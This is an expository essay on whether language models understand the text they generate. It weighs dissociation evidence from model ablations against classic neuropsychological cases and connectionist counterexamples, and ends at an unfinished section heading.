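# Dissociation tests of whether language models understand what they generate

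## Generation, comprehension and the logic of dissociation

Large language models can write a good story and then answer a simple question about it wrongly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) gives an example from GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. GPT-4 wrote a compelling story about three friends building a house, which included years of "sketching designs". When the researchers asked about the story, GPT-4 answered that it contained only one sketched design. This error raises the question of whether GPT-4 understood what it wrote.

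People who can write a story can nearly always follow it, except after brain damage, so the mistake would be baffling in a healthy adult. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, look for patients who have lost one ability and kept another, and infer that the two abilities depend on different parts of the mind. Researchers now try the same inference on language models. The inference is disputed even for people, and some differences between models and people strengthen it while others weaken it.

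Generation here means producing text in response to a prompt, which psycholinguists call "production". Comprehension means performance on tests that require choosing, judging or answering questions about text. Understanding means whatever comprehension tests are meant to be evidence of, not the test scores. West and colleagues use "understanding" for the scores themselves, which is convenient but makes the final step of the argument, from scores to understanding, look smaller than it is.

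The house story is also old. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an automated checker to find places where a story contradicts itself. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode made 0.113 such errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.711 for GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4. But they did not ask the models questions about the stories, so the results do not show whether the gap between writing and answering has closed.

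### How a decoder-only transformer works

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A transformer is a kind of neural network, and a decoder-only one does a single job: given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the machinery in detail. In the order in which text passes through them, the parts are:

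- Tokens. A preliminary program cuts the text into chunks, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Until recently models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", because their input consists of these chunks and not of letters.
- The input embedding. This is a large matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it stands for the token inside the model.
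- The residual stream. At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds to it: stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output.
- Attention heads. These move information between positions. Each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current one. Barolo's example is "bank", which starts with the same vector in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank" and ends with very different ones.
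- Feed-forward layers. These work on one position at a time. Their internal units are what researchers usually mean by a model's neurons.
- The output matrix. After the last layer, this matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score per token, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The result is the next-token distribution.

To generate text, the program picks a token from the next-token distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can draw the token at random according to the probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Researchers can also use next-token probabilities to calculate the probability of a sentence that someone else wrote, by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. They can therefore compare the probabilities of two sentences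 under a model without prompting it with a question about them.

One stack of weights (the learned numbers in all these matrices) both reads the prompt and writes the answer. GPT-4's story and its wrong answer about the designs came out of the same layers. The original transformer, by contrast, had an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output, a design that *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes as segregating understanding from generation. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) points out that the nearest thing to such a split in a decoder-only model is the pair formed by the input embedding and the output matrix. In some models, such as GPT-2, even these two are the same matrix by construction. In others, such as the Pythia models, training sets them separately, but the model still uses all the layers between them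 for both reading and writing.

This doesn't settle whether generation and comprehension have separate components, meaning parts that serve different abilities and can be damaged independently. A single stack might still contain heads or neurons that matter only for answering questions, and finding out requires examining the model.

Whether a model is a base model or an instruction-tuned model affects nearly every experiment. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, so it continues whatever text it is given and may follow a question with more questions. It can therefore fail a question-answering test simply because it doesn't treat the question as something to answer. Developers make an instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, by training a base model further on requests and good responses.

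### Single and double dissociation

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea of double dissociation to the physician Bouillaud, who held in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if each can fail without the other. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) sets out the usual definition, which comes from the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955. It requires one patient who performs normally on Task I and badly on Task II, and a second patient, with damage in a different place, who shows the reverse pattern.

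Here are invented scores out of 100 for a model and two damaged copies of it:

| | Task I: write a story | Task II: answer questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 90 | 88 |
| Copy A | 89 | 41 |
| Copy B | 44 | 87 |

Copy A alone is a single dissociation: damage impairs one task and spares another. Copies A and B together are a double dissociation.

A single dissociation is weak evidence because Task II may just be easier to disrupt. Davies gives an example from the psychologist Karl Lashley's work on rats. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while destroying as much as 50 per cent left the habit of running a simpler maze unaffected. The complex maze may only need more of whatever both mazes need, so the result doesn't require rats to have a special component for complex mazes.

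Copy B makes that explanation much harder to defend. If answering questions were simply the more demanding task, damage bad enough to ruin story-writing should have ruined question-answering too, but it didn't. Teuber called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". Davies thinks this is too strong, which seems right. Separate components are one possible explanation of the pattern, and we should accept it only if it is better than the alternatives.

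"Normally" and "badly" also need a standard of comparison. Neuropsychologists compare a patient's scores with those of healthy people, and the stricter neuropsychologists also compare the gap between the patient's two scores with the gaps in a control group. *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* does this, following a criterion from the neuropsychologist John Crawford and colleagues. If a patient scores 20 points lower on one test than on the other, the gap is unremarkable when healthy people show a similar one.

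### Three ways to look for one in a model

The easiest method is the task contrast, which compares an undamaged model's scores on two tasks. The house story is a task contrast with one item. Because the model hasn't been damaged, there are no earlier scores to compare with, and a score of 90 for stories and 60 for questions might only mean that the questions were hard. Researchers usually use human scores for comparison. That helps, but it assumes that the two tasks are related in the same way for people as for models, which is close to what the experiment is meant to test.

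Ablation is closer to neuropsychology. The experimenter disables part of a model, runs both tasks again and measures what changed. Some researchers call this lesioning. A component can be disabled by setting its output to zero, replacing it with its average over many inputs, or swapping in its output from another input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model into internal states that never occur in normal use, in which case a lower score may reflect general disruption and be weak evidence of the component's function.

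*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in six models across 46 tasks. The researchers disabled the neurons most important to each task and measured the effect on all the other tasks. Disabling language neurons disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models mostly reasoned as before but made errors of syntax and word form. When the researchers disabled neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This resembles a double dissociation between linguistic form and reasoning, which a model could show without having any division between generation and comprehension.

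The third method is to fine-tune the model on one ability and then measure the other. If generation improves while comprehension scores stay flat, or the reverse, the two abilities have dissociated. Neuropsychologists who study dissociations assume that injury removes parts of the system and adds no new ones, which they call subtractivity. Fine-tuning can violate this assumption, because a model that does well on one task after training may have acquired a new mechanism for it. The result would then be weak evidence of how the original model was organised.

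Models are better subjects than patients in some respects. Neuropsychologists have to assume, without being able to check, that two patients had the same mental architecture before their injuries, whereas two ablated copies of one model are known to have started with identical weights. An experimenter can also damage the same model repeatedly and undo the damage each time. But Ferrando and colleagues note that later parts of a model sometimes compensate when an earlier part is disabled, so a preserved score doesn't prove that the disabled part was unused.

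### Competence and performance

All three methods use scores, and a score is an imperfect guide to an ability. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction for machines without relying on "knowledge". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly.

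This distinction differs from the one between generation and comprehension, though the two are easy to confuse. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that performance covers comprehension as well as production. Both GPT-4's answer about the sketches and the story were therefore performances.

When a model performs below its competence, the cause is often the format of the test. For example, to test whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", one can show it both sentences and ask it to reply with 1 or 2, or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. The second method often gives better results. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found the same kind of gap in analogical reasoning, reflective reasoning and word prediction. More demanding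 formats produced lower scores, especially in models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that cannot respond in the format of a false-belief test (a test of whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief) but may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest treating the probabilities a model gives to strings of text as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance, if that distinction applies to models at all. Some evidence supports this: *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compares base models with their chat versions and finds that instruction tuning improves performance but hardly changes competence,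 which it measures from the models' internal activity. The rule is probably too simple, since a capacity might show up only when a model works through a problem at length. Millière and Rathkopf point out that models often fail when they must answer immediately and succeed when they can write out intermediate steps. They also describe interference, where a model contains a sound mechanism for a task but another process disrupts it. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces errors in balancing parentheses to such interference.

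Most comprehension tests are also generation tests, which is a problem for dissociation tests. To answer a question about a story, the model has to produce an answer in the required form. It can score low on comprehension only because it fails to do this, even if it processed the story correctly.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that leads from the house story to a verdict on understanding goes like this:

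1. Two scores come apart: a model does well on a generation task and badly on a comprehension task.
2. So the two abilities rest on separate components.
3. So the model can generate text without comprehending it.
4. So it does not understand what it generates.

Each step needs its own support, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the next.

Showing that two scores dissociate takes reliable tests, a sensible standard for comparing them and enough items to rule out chance. Bates and colleagues add that a gap between two scores means more when the scores normally rise and fall together. The direction of the gap also varies. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that much work on self-correcting models assumes they are better at checking answers than at producing them, the reverse of what West and colleagues found. Both may be right, since the two bodies of work use different kinds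 of task. If so, "generation exceeds comprehension" describes certain pairs of tasks and perhaps not models in general.

Inferring separate components from a dissociation requires showing that they explain it better than alternatives such as differences in difficulty, format or demand on some shared capacity. A double dissociation rules out some of these alternatives, but not all. Chater and Ganis, in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations typically fail to reveal the modules of a modular system.

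Even if generation and comprehension use separate components, it doesn't follow that the model generates without comprehending, because separate parts can work together. A car's engine and steering can fail independently, but a normal drive uses both. Establishing step 3 requires showing that the model still generates well when comprehension is gone or nearly gone, and that the same holds in the undamaged model people use. A comprehension score of 60 doesn't show this, because it is far from zero. Step 3 could also be true without step 2, if the same components did both jobs but handled comprehension badly. So a failure to find separate components wouldn't show that GPT-4 comprehended its own story.

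The last step goes beyond the experiments. It rests on the assumption that failing comprehension tests is strong enough evidence about understanding to outweigh whatever the story itself might show. Whether that is true depends on what understanding is, which is disputed. Saldaña Ulloa, whose experiments concern this division between reading and writing, makes no claim about understanding.

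## Brain-damaged patients whose speech and comprehension come apart

Neuropsychologists worked out how to infer separate components from dissociating scores by studying animals and patients, long before anyone tried this on language models. The main reason for caution about the inference came from Lashley's rats, which lost a complex maze habit but kept a simpler one. But Davies reports that Lashley also found a localized function. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only when the damage hit one visual area, whereas they lost the maze habit after damage of that size anywhere in the cortex.

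Teuber met the same problem in 1955 with damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, which impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the ability to do so by touch survived, that might only mean that sight is easier to disrupt, which Teuber called "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". To complete the double dissociation, he wanted a second lesion that impaired touch and spared sight. He required the two lesions to be in different places because he was asking where functions are in the brain. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who began work in the 1960s, are more interested in the parts of the mind and usually drop this requirement.

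### Two patients with opposite memory losses

In the 1960s most psychologists thought that new information entered a short-term store, which held a few items for several seconds, and passed from there into long-term memory. Surgeons had removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of the patient HM's brain, and afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory. But he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which is a normal short-term span. His case fitted the model, with the short-term store intact and a later stage damaged.

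*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes KF, a 28-year-old man who had fractured his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He repeated single digits perfectly, but managed only 12 of 20 two-digit strings and 1 of 20 four-digit strings. His long-term learning, however, was close to normal. He scored 14.5 on a word-pair learning test, on which people in their twenties averaged 15.72. He learned a list of ten words in seven trials, while healthy people averaged nine, and he still remembered seven of the words two months later.

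Warrington and Shallice then checked whether something other than memory explained the failures:

- Hearing. KF tapped whenever he heard a particular digit in a list read at one item per second. He caught all 20 targets.
- Speaking. He pointed to the digits on a card instead of saying them, and got 15 of 20 pairs right, which is not much better than 12.
- Type of input. With printed digits he got 19 of 20 pairs right. The weakness therefore seemed to concern mainly what he heard, although each printed digit also stayed in view for longer than a spoken one lasts.

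When Warrington first told Shallice about KF, Shallice replied that the pattern was "theoretically impossible". The chain model did rule it out, because a damaged short-term store should have kept new information out of long-term memory. KF's case therefore provides most of the evidence against the chain model, while HM's is consistent with it. HM's case rules out a different explanation of KF's, that repeating digits is just harder than long-term learning. Together, the two cases favour a model with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store for speech. However, in *Impairments of auditory-verbal short-term memory*, Shallice and Papagno (2019) were still asking whether selective losses of this store exist.

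A single patient can therefore be strong evidence against the leading theory if the theory rules out what the patient does. Davies also describes GR, a patient who read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". According to the dominant theory, readers must convert print into sound before they can reach its meaning. GR got the meaning roughly right despite getting the sound entirely wrong.

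This bears on GPT-4's story about the house, because many people assume that writing a story requires every ability needed to follow it, plus more. That is also a chain model, so one clear case of generation without comprehension would refute it, even without a second case showing the reverse, though it is difficult to establish that comprehension is clearly absent.

### How one capacity can look like two

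The most common misleading dissociation is what Shallice calls a resource artefact, which arises when one task requires more of a shared capacity than the other. Suppose that repeating a sentence and answering a question about it draw on the same capacity, of which a healthy person has 100 units. Repeating requires 40 units and answering requires 80, and anyone with less than a task requires scores in proportion to what they have. If a lesion destroys 60 units, the remaining 40 are enough for the patient to score 100 per cent on repeating but only 50 per cent on answering. The lesion only reduced the shared capacity, but the scores suggest damage to a separate component for answering questions.

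A shared capacity can even imitate a double dissociation. Bates and colleagues imagine two patients, one with 75 per cent of a capacity left and the other with 30 per cent. On a "steady" task, scores fall in step with capacity. On a "steep" task, scores hold up until about 30 per cent of the capacity has gone and then fall quickly. With invented scores for the steep task, the patients might look like this:

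| | Steady task | Steep task |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with 75% of capacity | 75 | 98 |
| Patient with 30% of capacity | 30 | 10 |

The two patients differ only in how much they have lost, but the mildly injured patient does better on the steep task and the badly injured patient does better on the steady task.

Shallice guards against this artefact by comparing the patients with each other on each task. Here the mildly injured patient scores higher on both tasks, 75 to 30 and 98 to 10. If two people differ only in the amount of one capacity, and more of it never lowers a score, the person with more can't score lower on either task. A double dissociation therefore rules out this artefact only if each patient beats the other on one task. The two invented copies of a language model described earlier pass this test, since one is better at writing stories and the other at answering questions.

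Crossed scores don't prove that each task has its own component. Both tasks might use the same two components to different degrees, so that damage to one component mainly hurts the first task and damage to the other mainly hurts the second. Some systems also produce crossed scores without having separate components.

### What neuropsychologists have to assume

Getting from a patient's scores to the structure of a healthy mind takes three assumptions, which Davies sets out.

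Explaining a lost ability by a damaged component assumes modularity, the idea that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. These components need not be innate or sealed off from one another, though some stricter theories say they are.

Subtractivity, the assumption that brain injury removes components of the mind but adds none, lets neuropsychologists draw conclusions about the healthy mind from an injured one. On this assumption, any component that still works after the injury was there before it. Patients do find workarounds, but these are consistent with subtractivity as long as they reuse surviving components rather than rely on a new one built by the brain.

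Universality is the assumption that all healthy people have the same components, even if these work better in some people than in others. Under this assumption, neuropsychologists can treat HM and KF as two damaged versions of one system. They still can't average patients together, because two patients with the same diagnosis may have different damage and the average may describe neither of them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from single cases.

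Strokes cause many of the injuries, and Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, points out that a stroke's boundaries depend on the blood vessels and are unlikely to match those of any functional area. A stroke can therefore damage two unrelated components because they are neighbours, so losing two abilities together is weak evidence that they share a component. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, recall the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's observation that lesions rarely affect just one function or remove any function completely. They add that such mixed cases do little to settle whether the mind is modular, since defenders of modularity can say a case isn't pure enough and critics can count it as evidence against modularity.

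### Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

Silveri cites speech and comprehension as the prototypical double dissociation, as do Ramminger and colleagues. The evidence goes back to the nineteenth-century surgeon Paul Broca and his patient Louis Victor Leborgne, who had lost his speech 21 years before Broca met him. According to W. W. Norton's *Localization Theory Revived*, Leborgne could say only "tan" but understood what people said to him, pointed to objects they named, and answered questions about numbers by holding up fingers.

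Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia, which typically follows damage to the left frontal lobe, speak with effort in telegraphic phrases, leaving out articles and verb endings. They seem to know what they want to say and to understand most of what they hear. Wernicke's aphasia usually follows damage further back, in the left temporal lobe. People with it speak fluently and use varied grammatical constructions, but understand poorly. These simplified descriptions make speaking and comprehending look like almost entirely separate abilities.

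Caramazza and Zurif (1976), in *Dissociation of Algorithmic and Heuristic Processes in Language Comprehension*, tested whether comprehension is intact in Broca's aphasia. They read sentences aloud and asked participants to choose which of two pictures matched each one. Five participants had Broca's aphasia, five had Wernicke's aphasia, five had conduction aphasia (which mainly impairs the ability to repeat speech), and five were hospital patients without neurological illness.

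Some sentences were easy to interpret from the words alone. In "The apple that the boy is eating is red", only the boy can be eating. Others depended on grammar. In "The cat that the dog is biting is black", either animal could bite the other. A third group described unlikely events, such as a man biting a dog. The critical trials were those in which the wrong picture swapped the roles, such as the cat biting the dog, because a single word was enough to rule out other wrong pictures.

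On these trials, the people with Broca's aphasia got about 90 per cent right when the words alone gave the answer, but fell to chance when they needed the grammar. Caramazza and Zurif concluded that these patients lack grammar in both production and comprehension and had been relying on plausibility, so the supposed dissociation between the two does not hold for them. In earlier work that supports this, the two researchers and their colleagues asked people with Broca's aphasia to point to the words in a written sentence that went best together. The patients linked the nouns and verbs but misplaced the articles, which they also drop in speech.

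The experiment was small: each group's score for one type of sentence with swapped roles rests on ten answers, two from each of five people. People with conduction aphasia failed on the same sentences, yet their own speech contained varied grammatical patterns, as *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia* also notes. If one damaged grammar mechanism explains both the speech and comprehension problems in Broca's aphasia, it isn't obvious why people with conduction aphasia should have only the comprehension problem. Caramazza and Zurif suggest that conduction aphasia cuts a connection to an intact grammar area, which is possible but does not follow from their data.

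Another possible explanation is reduced working memory, which *Comprehension of Complex Sentences in the Persian-Speaking Patients With Aphasia* lists among the main explanations for failures of this kind. The failures would then be an artefact of limited processing resources. *Effect of Bilateral Opercular Syndrome on Speech Perception* shows how hard it is to choose between explanations. It describes two patients who had severe trouble producing speech but understood simple sentences well. One struggled with sentences like the one about the cat and the dog, but she also had a poor short-term memory for speech sounds. The other coped fairly well with complex sentences, but her lesion seemed to have spared part of Broca's area.

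Wernicke's aphasia does not cleanly separate speech from comprehension either. Caramazza and Zurif describe the speech as "informationally empty". Speakers use vague phrases in place of nouns, or choose the wrong noun. This would count as intact generation only on a test that scored fluency and grammar and ignored content. Comprehension is also hard to test, because people with a severe loss cannot understand the instructions. The Wernicke's group did fairly well on the comprehension test, probably because Caramazza and Zurif had picked people who could understand the instructions, and they could not interpret the pattern of results.

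### A woman who finished other people's phrases

The patient who looks most like a language model is a woman whom the neurologists Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described in 1968. *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man* (Geschwind, 1965) gives an earlier account of her. She lived for almost ten years after severe gas poisoning. In that time she never showed any sign of understanding language, and she never spontaneously expressed a thought in words. But she echoed what people said to her and learned songs written after she fell ill. Whitaker reports in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization* that she articulated normally and could complete songs and proverbs from their first lines. When someone said "Ask me no questions", she answered "I'll tell you no lies".

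After her death, the neurologists found that Broca's area, Wernicke's area and the fibres joining them were intact, while most of the surrounding cortex had degenerated. Geschwind proposed that the speech areas had been disconnected from the rest of the brain. On his account, she could still hear and repeat words, but they aroused no associations, and nothing from elsewhere in the brain reached the speech areas to be put into words.

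Her completions show that someone can produce fitting words without any sign of understanding them. But they were all fixed phrases she had heard before, and nobody reported her composing a new sentence. Her failure to show comprehension is also ambiguous, because she could do nothing for herself and may have been unable to respond to things she understood. Completing a proverb also takes some recognition of its first half. Geschwind (1974) concluded that comprehension is not a single ability, since she managed some tasks that required telling phrases apart and failed at others.

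Cases like hers are very rare. López-Barroso, Paredes-Pacheco and colleagues (2023) report in *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression of mixed transcortical aphasia* that one study found 4 among 1,200 stroke patients and several others found none. They also say there is little evidence for Geschwind's explanation. The same symptoms have followed a single stroke in the frontal lobe or in the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain, and such a stroke would not cut off the speech areas in the way he described. In some patients, the right hemisphere may do the repeating. In others, the damage may have weakened the control that normally stops people from echoing what they hear.

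López-Barroso and colleagues mention that a few patients with this syndrome can name pictures but have trouble matching a spoken word to the right picture. This comes closer to generation without comprehension, because these patients can produce the correct word for something and still fail a test of understanding that word. But naming a picture is a much simpler task than writing a story.

### Writing without reading

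Pure alexia is the loss of reading in someone who can still write. An essay in The New York Review of Books retells the case of one of the neurologist Jules Dejerine's patients, a businessman who woke up one morning unable to read. His speech and comprehension were normal, and he could still write, but he could not read what he had written. In pure agraphia, people lose the ability to write but can still read and speak. *Agraphia selective for written spelling. An experimental case study* (1974) concludes that a lesion can cause an even narrower loss, impairing written spelling separately from oral spelling.

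Alexia and agraphia together form a double dissociation between reading and writing, but neither separates composing a message from comprehending it. People with agraphia have lost a route from language to the hand. The businessman only superficially resembles GPT-4 failing on its own story, because what he had lost was a route from the eyes into language. He understood speech perfectly well, so he would presumably have understood his own letter if someone had read it to him.

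### Shared regions in healthy brains

Measurements of brain activity also count against a sharp division between speaking and comprehending. Whitaker reports that electrical activity before speaking was greater over Broca's area than over other areas that control the face, whereas activity before spitting or coughing was spread evenly across both hemispheres. The study of Persian speakers cites imaging evidence that Broca's area and several temporal regions form a network for comprehending sentences. Broca's area therefore seems to take part in both speaking and comprehending, and Silveri notes that one region can serve several functions. But these findings don't show that the whole network serves both, or that either one depends on Broca's area.

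Brain injury can take away speech movements, reading or writing and leave most other language abilities intact. When it affects grammar or meaning, speech and comprehension separate only partly. People with Broca's aphasia have trouble with grammar when they listen as well as when they speak, and people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. None of these patients could compose a new and sensible story that they couldn't understand.

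## Systems that show double dissociations without separate components

Suppose a neurologist found one person who wrote sensible new stories without understanding them, and another who understood stories but couldn't write them. This double dissociation would not settle whether writing and understanding have separate components, because several systems whose workings we know show the same pattern without having separate components. Some of these systems are physical and others are small neural networks, and they are counterexamples to different versions of the inference from double dissociations to separate components.

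### A circuit that copies and stores

In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis damaged an electrical system that performs two tasks on a stream of a's and b's. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps outputting the letter that was present at a certain moment and ignores later ones. A control signal switches it between the tasks. Chater and Ganis cut each wire in turn and then damaged each component in turn, most of them in four different ways. Five lesions destroyed only repetition, nine destroyed only rehearsal and 16 destroyed both.

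The circuit is a flip-flop, the basic component of a computer's memory registers, made of seven simple logic gates. When its control signal is on, the input passes through to the output. When the signal is off, the circuit blocks the input and a loop keeps the output at its last value. A neuropsychologist who saw only the results above might infer separate components for repetition, rehearsal and choosing between them, and attribute the 16 double losses to damage to the third, but the circuit has no such components.

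One can also describe the circuit more coarsely, as a gate that admits letters followed by a unit that holds and outputs the latest one. This description is more accurate than the three boxes, but both tasks use both parts, so anyone who trusted the double dissociation would have rejected it.

Chater and Ganis blame the assumption that damage only reduces the amount of some resource in a component. A gate that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1 can fail by always outputting 0, always outputting 1, or copying one input. Equally severe failures can therefore affect the two tasks quite differently.

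In this example, the double dissociation still supports a more modest inference, that the two tasks really differ. The loop matters for storing a letter but not for copying one, so a well-placed cut in it should impair only rehearsal. But the dissociation is poor evidence of how many components the circuit has or what each of them does.

### Allergies, blisters and fruit-picking

Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) gives everyday examples, including food allergies. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. This doesn't show that the body has separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. Some chemical process presumably differs between the two foods, but nearly everything else is shared. A double dissociation can therefore be arbitrarily extreme even when the separate parts are tiny.

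In Chater's second case, neither task has even a tiny part of its own. A javelin thrower with blisters from too much practice throws badly but can still put the shot, and a shot-putter with blisters has the opposite problem. Both events use the same hand, arm and body, but they put pressure on different patches of skin.

The third case lacks even that difference in use. Most people stand and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures their right hand can't write but can pick fruit with their left. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The two tasks normally use the same parts, and they dissociate only because people have different workarounds for them.

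The same thing could happen in a language model, since later parts of a model sometimes compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier part. If the compensation were good enough for answering a multiple-choice question but not for writing a paragraph, only the writing score would fall, even though both tasks normally relied on the disabled part.

Double dissociations can also occur between parts of a single system. Davies repeats Shallice's example of one patient who sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another who has the reverse problem. Different cells handle the two positions, but they belong to one continuous map of the visual field, so it would be odd to call them two systems. Similarly, if disabling some neurons in a model made its stories about boats worse and disabling others made its stories about trains worse, few people would conclude that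 it had two story-writing systems.

Chater still thinks patients can provide strong evidence. Even a single dissociation counts heavily against a class of theories if none of them can reproduce it, as KF's memory loss counted against the chain model. He objects to using double dissociation as a general rule for finding the parts of the mind.

### A network that loses concrete or abstract words

The best-known counterexample is a model of deep dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, simulated the disorder with artificial neural networks. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes the network they used to study concreteness and two patients with opposite deficits. PW read 67 per cent of concrete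 words and 13 per cent of abstract ones, while CAV read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones.

The network learned to read 40 words. Activity passes through it in this order:

- 32 units stand for letters in particular positions.
- 10 intermediate units connect the letters to meanings.
- 98 units stand for features of meaning. They exchange signals with 10 "clean-up" units, which turn a roughly correct meaning into the exact one.
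- 10 more intermediate units connect meanings to sounds.
- 61 units stand for speech sounds, with 10 clean-up units of their own.

Plaut reported the lesions in more detail in 1995, and Davies gives the figures. Removing 20 per cent of the connections from the letters to the first intermediate units severely impaired performance on abstract words but largely spared performance on concrete ones. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to their clean-up units impaired performance on concrete words more than on abstract ones.

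All of these connections take part in reading both kinds of word. But concrete words have more features of meaning in this network, so it develops a stronger clean-up process for them during training. Abstract words have fewer features and depend more on a good first approximation from the letters. Each lesion therefore impairs reading more for the words that rely more on the damaged connections.

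This refutes the idea that opposite deficits require separate components for concrete and abstract words. It doesn't show that a system without internal divisions can produce such deficits, because the two lesions damaged pathways with different functions. Bullinaria thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call these pathways "modules", and would prefer that people stop using the word.

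Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested a simpler network with no intermediate units, in which letters connected to features of meaning and those features connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse, so damage at one site was enough to produce opposite deficits. Damage to the connections among the meaning features hurt concrete words more in nearly every copy.

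For the first result, Malharin and colleagues scored each copy by how far its output was from the correct meaning, and counted a copy as a reversal if its average error was larger for concrete words. The result is weaker than it sounds because they did not test whether each difference in error was larger than chance would produce, and some small reversals are to be expected among 100 copies.

### Random damage and network size

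In a 2000 chapter called *Why double dissociations don't mean much*, Juola and Plunkett made the more radical claim that random damage can produce opposite deficits in a network with a single route, rather than two pathways that do different jobs. Davies describes a larger experiment of the same kind by Plunkett and Bandelow in 2006. Their network learned to turn 2,280 nouns into plurals and 946 verbs into past tenses, and got more than 96 per cent right in every category, including irregular words. Plunkett and Bandelow then made 13,720 damaged copies of the network, each missing a random 1 per cent of its connections.

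Under the strictest criterion, a copy had to keep at least 95 per cent of its original performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50 per cent on the other. In total, 126 copies met this criterion by retaining regular verbs and losing irregular ones, and one copy showed the reverse. That one copy is enough to complete a double dissociation, so a double dissociation doesn't logically require two routes.

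The chance that two damaged copies drawn at random would form this double dissociation is only 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720), or about 1.3 in a million. But neuropsychologists look for unusual cases to publish rather than drawing patients at random, and anyone who examined all 13,720 copies would find the pair. The imbalance of 126 to 1 may therefore be more informative than the existence of the pair. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that a theory with two routes gives no reason to expect one deficit to be so much more common than the other.

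Bullinaria and Chater had already argued in 1995 that many such results come from networks that are too small. Bullinaria's explanation is that hidden units (units between input and output) make both positive and negative contributions to an output. These partly cancel, so one unit's contribution can be larger than the total. Removing that unit may reverse the answer, so the single unit is acting as a module. This happened often in a network with 30 hidden units and rarely in one with 100 trained on the same task. As networks grew, the double dissociations turned into single ones, in which irregular items were always lost more easily. Avoiding the artefact can take tens or even hundreds of times more hidden units than the task needs.

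Bullinaria later found an exception in a network with 100 hidden units. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones during training, their frequency roughly offset the disadvantage of being irregular. Whether regular or irregular items were more impaired then depended on the amount and type of damage, and some combinations of the two produced a full double dissociation. This took careful tuning, but natural language has a similar balance, since rare irregular words tend to become regular or fall out of use.

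Large language models are far bigger than any of these networks, so random damage is less likely to produce the small-network artefact. But experimenters usually disable the parts with the largest effects, so single influential units are still a problem. Ordinary prose is also probably much more common in training data than passages followed by questions and answers, which may make writing more robust to damage than question-answering, regardless of whether the two abilities rely on separate components.

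### Patterns that one resource can and cannot produce

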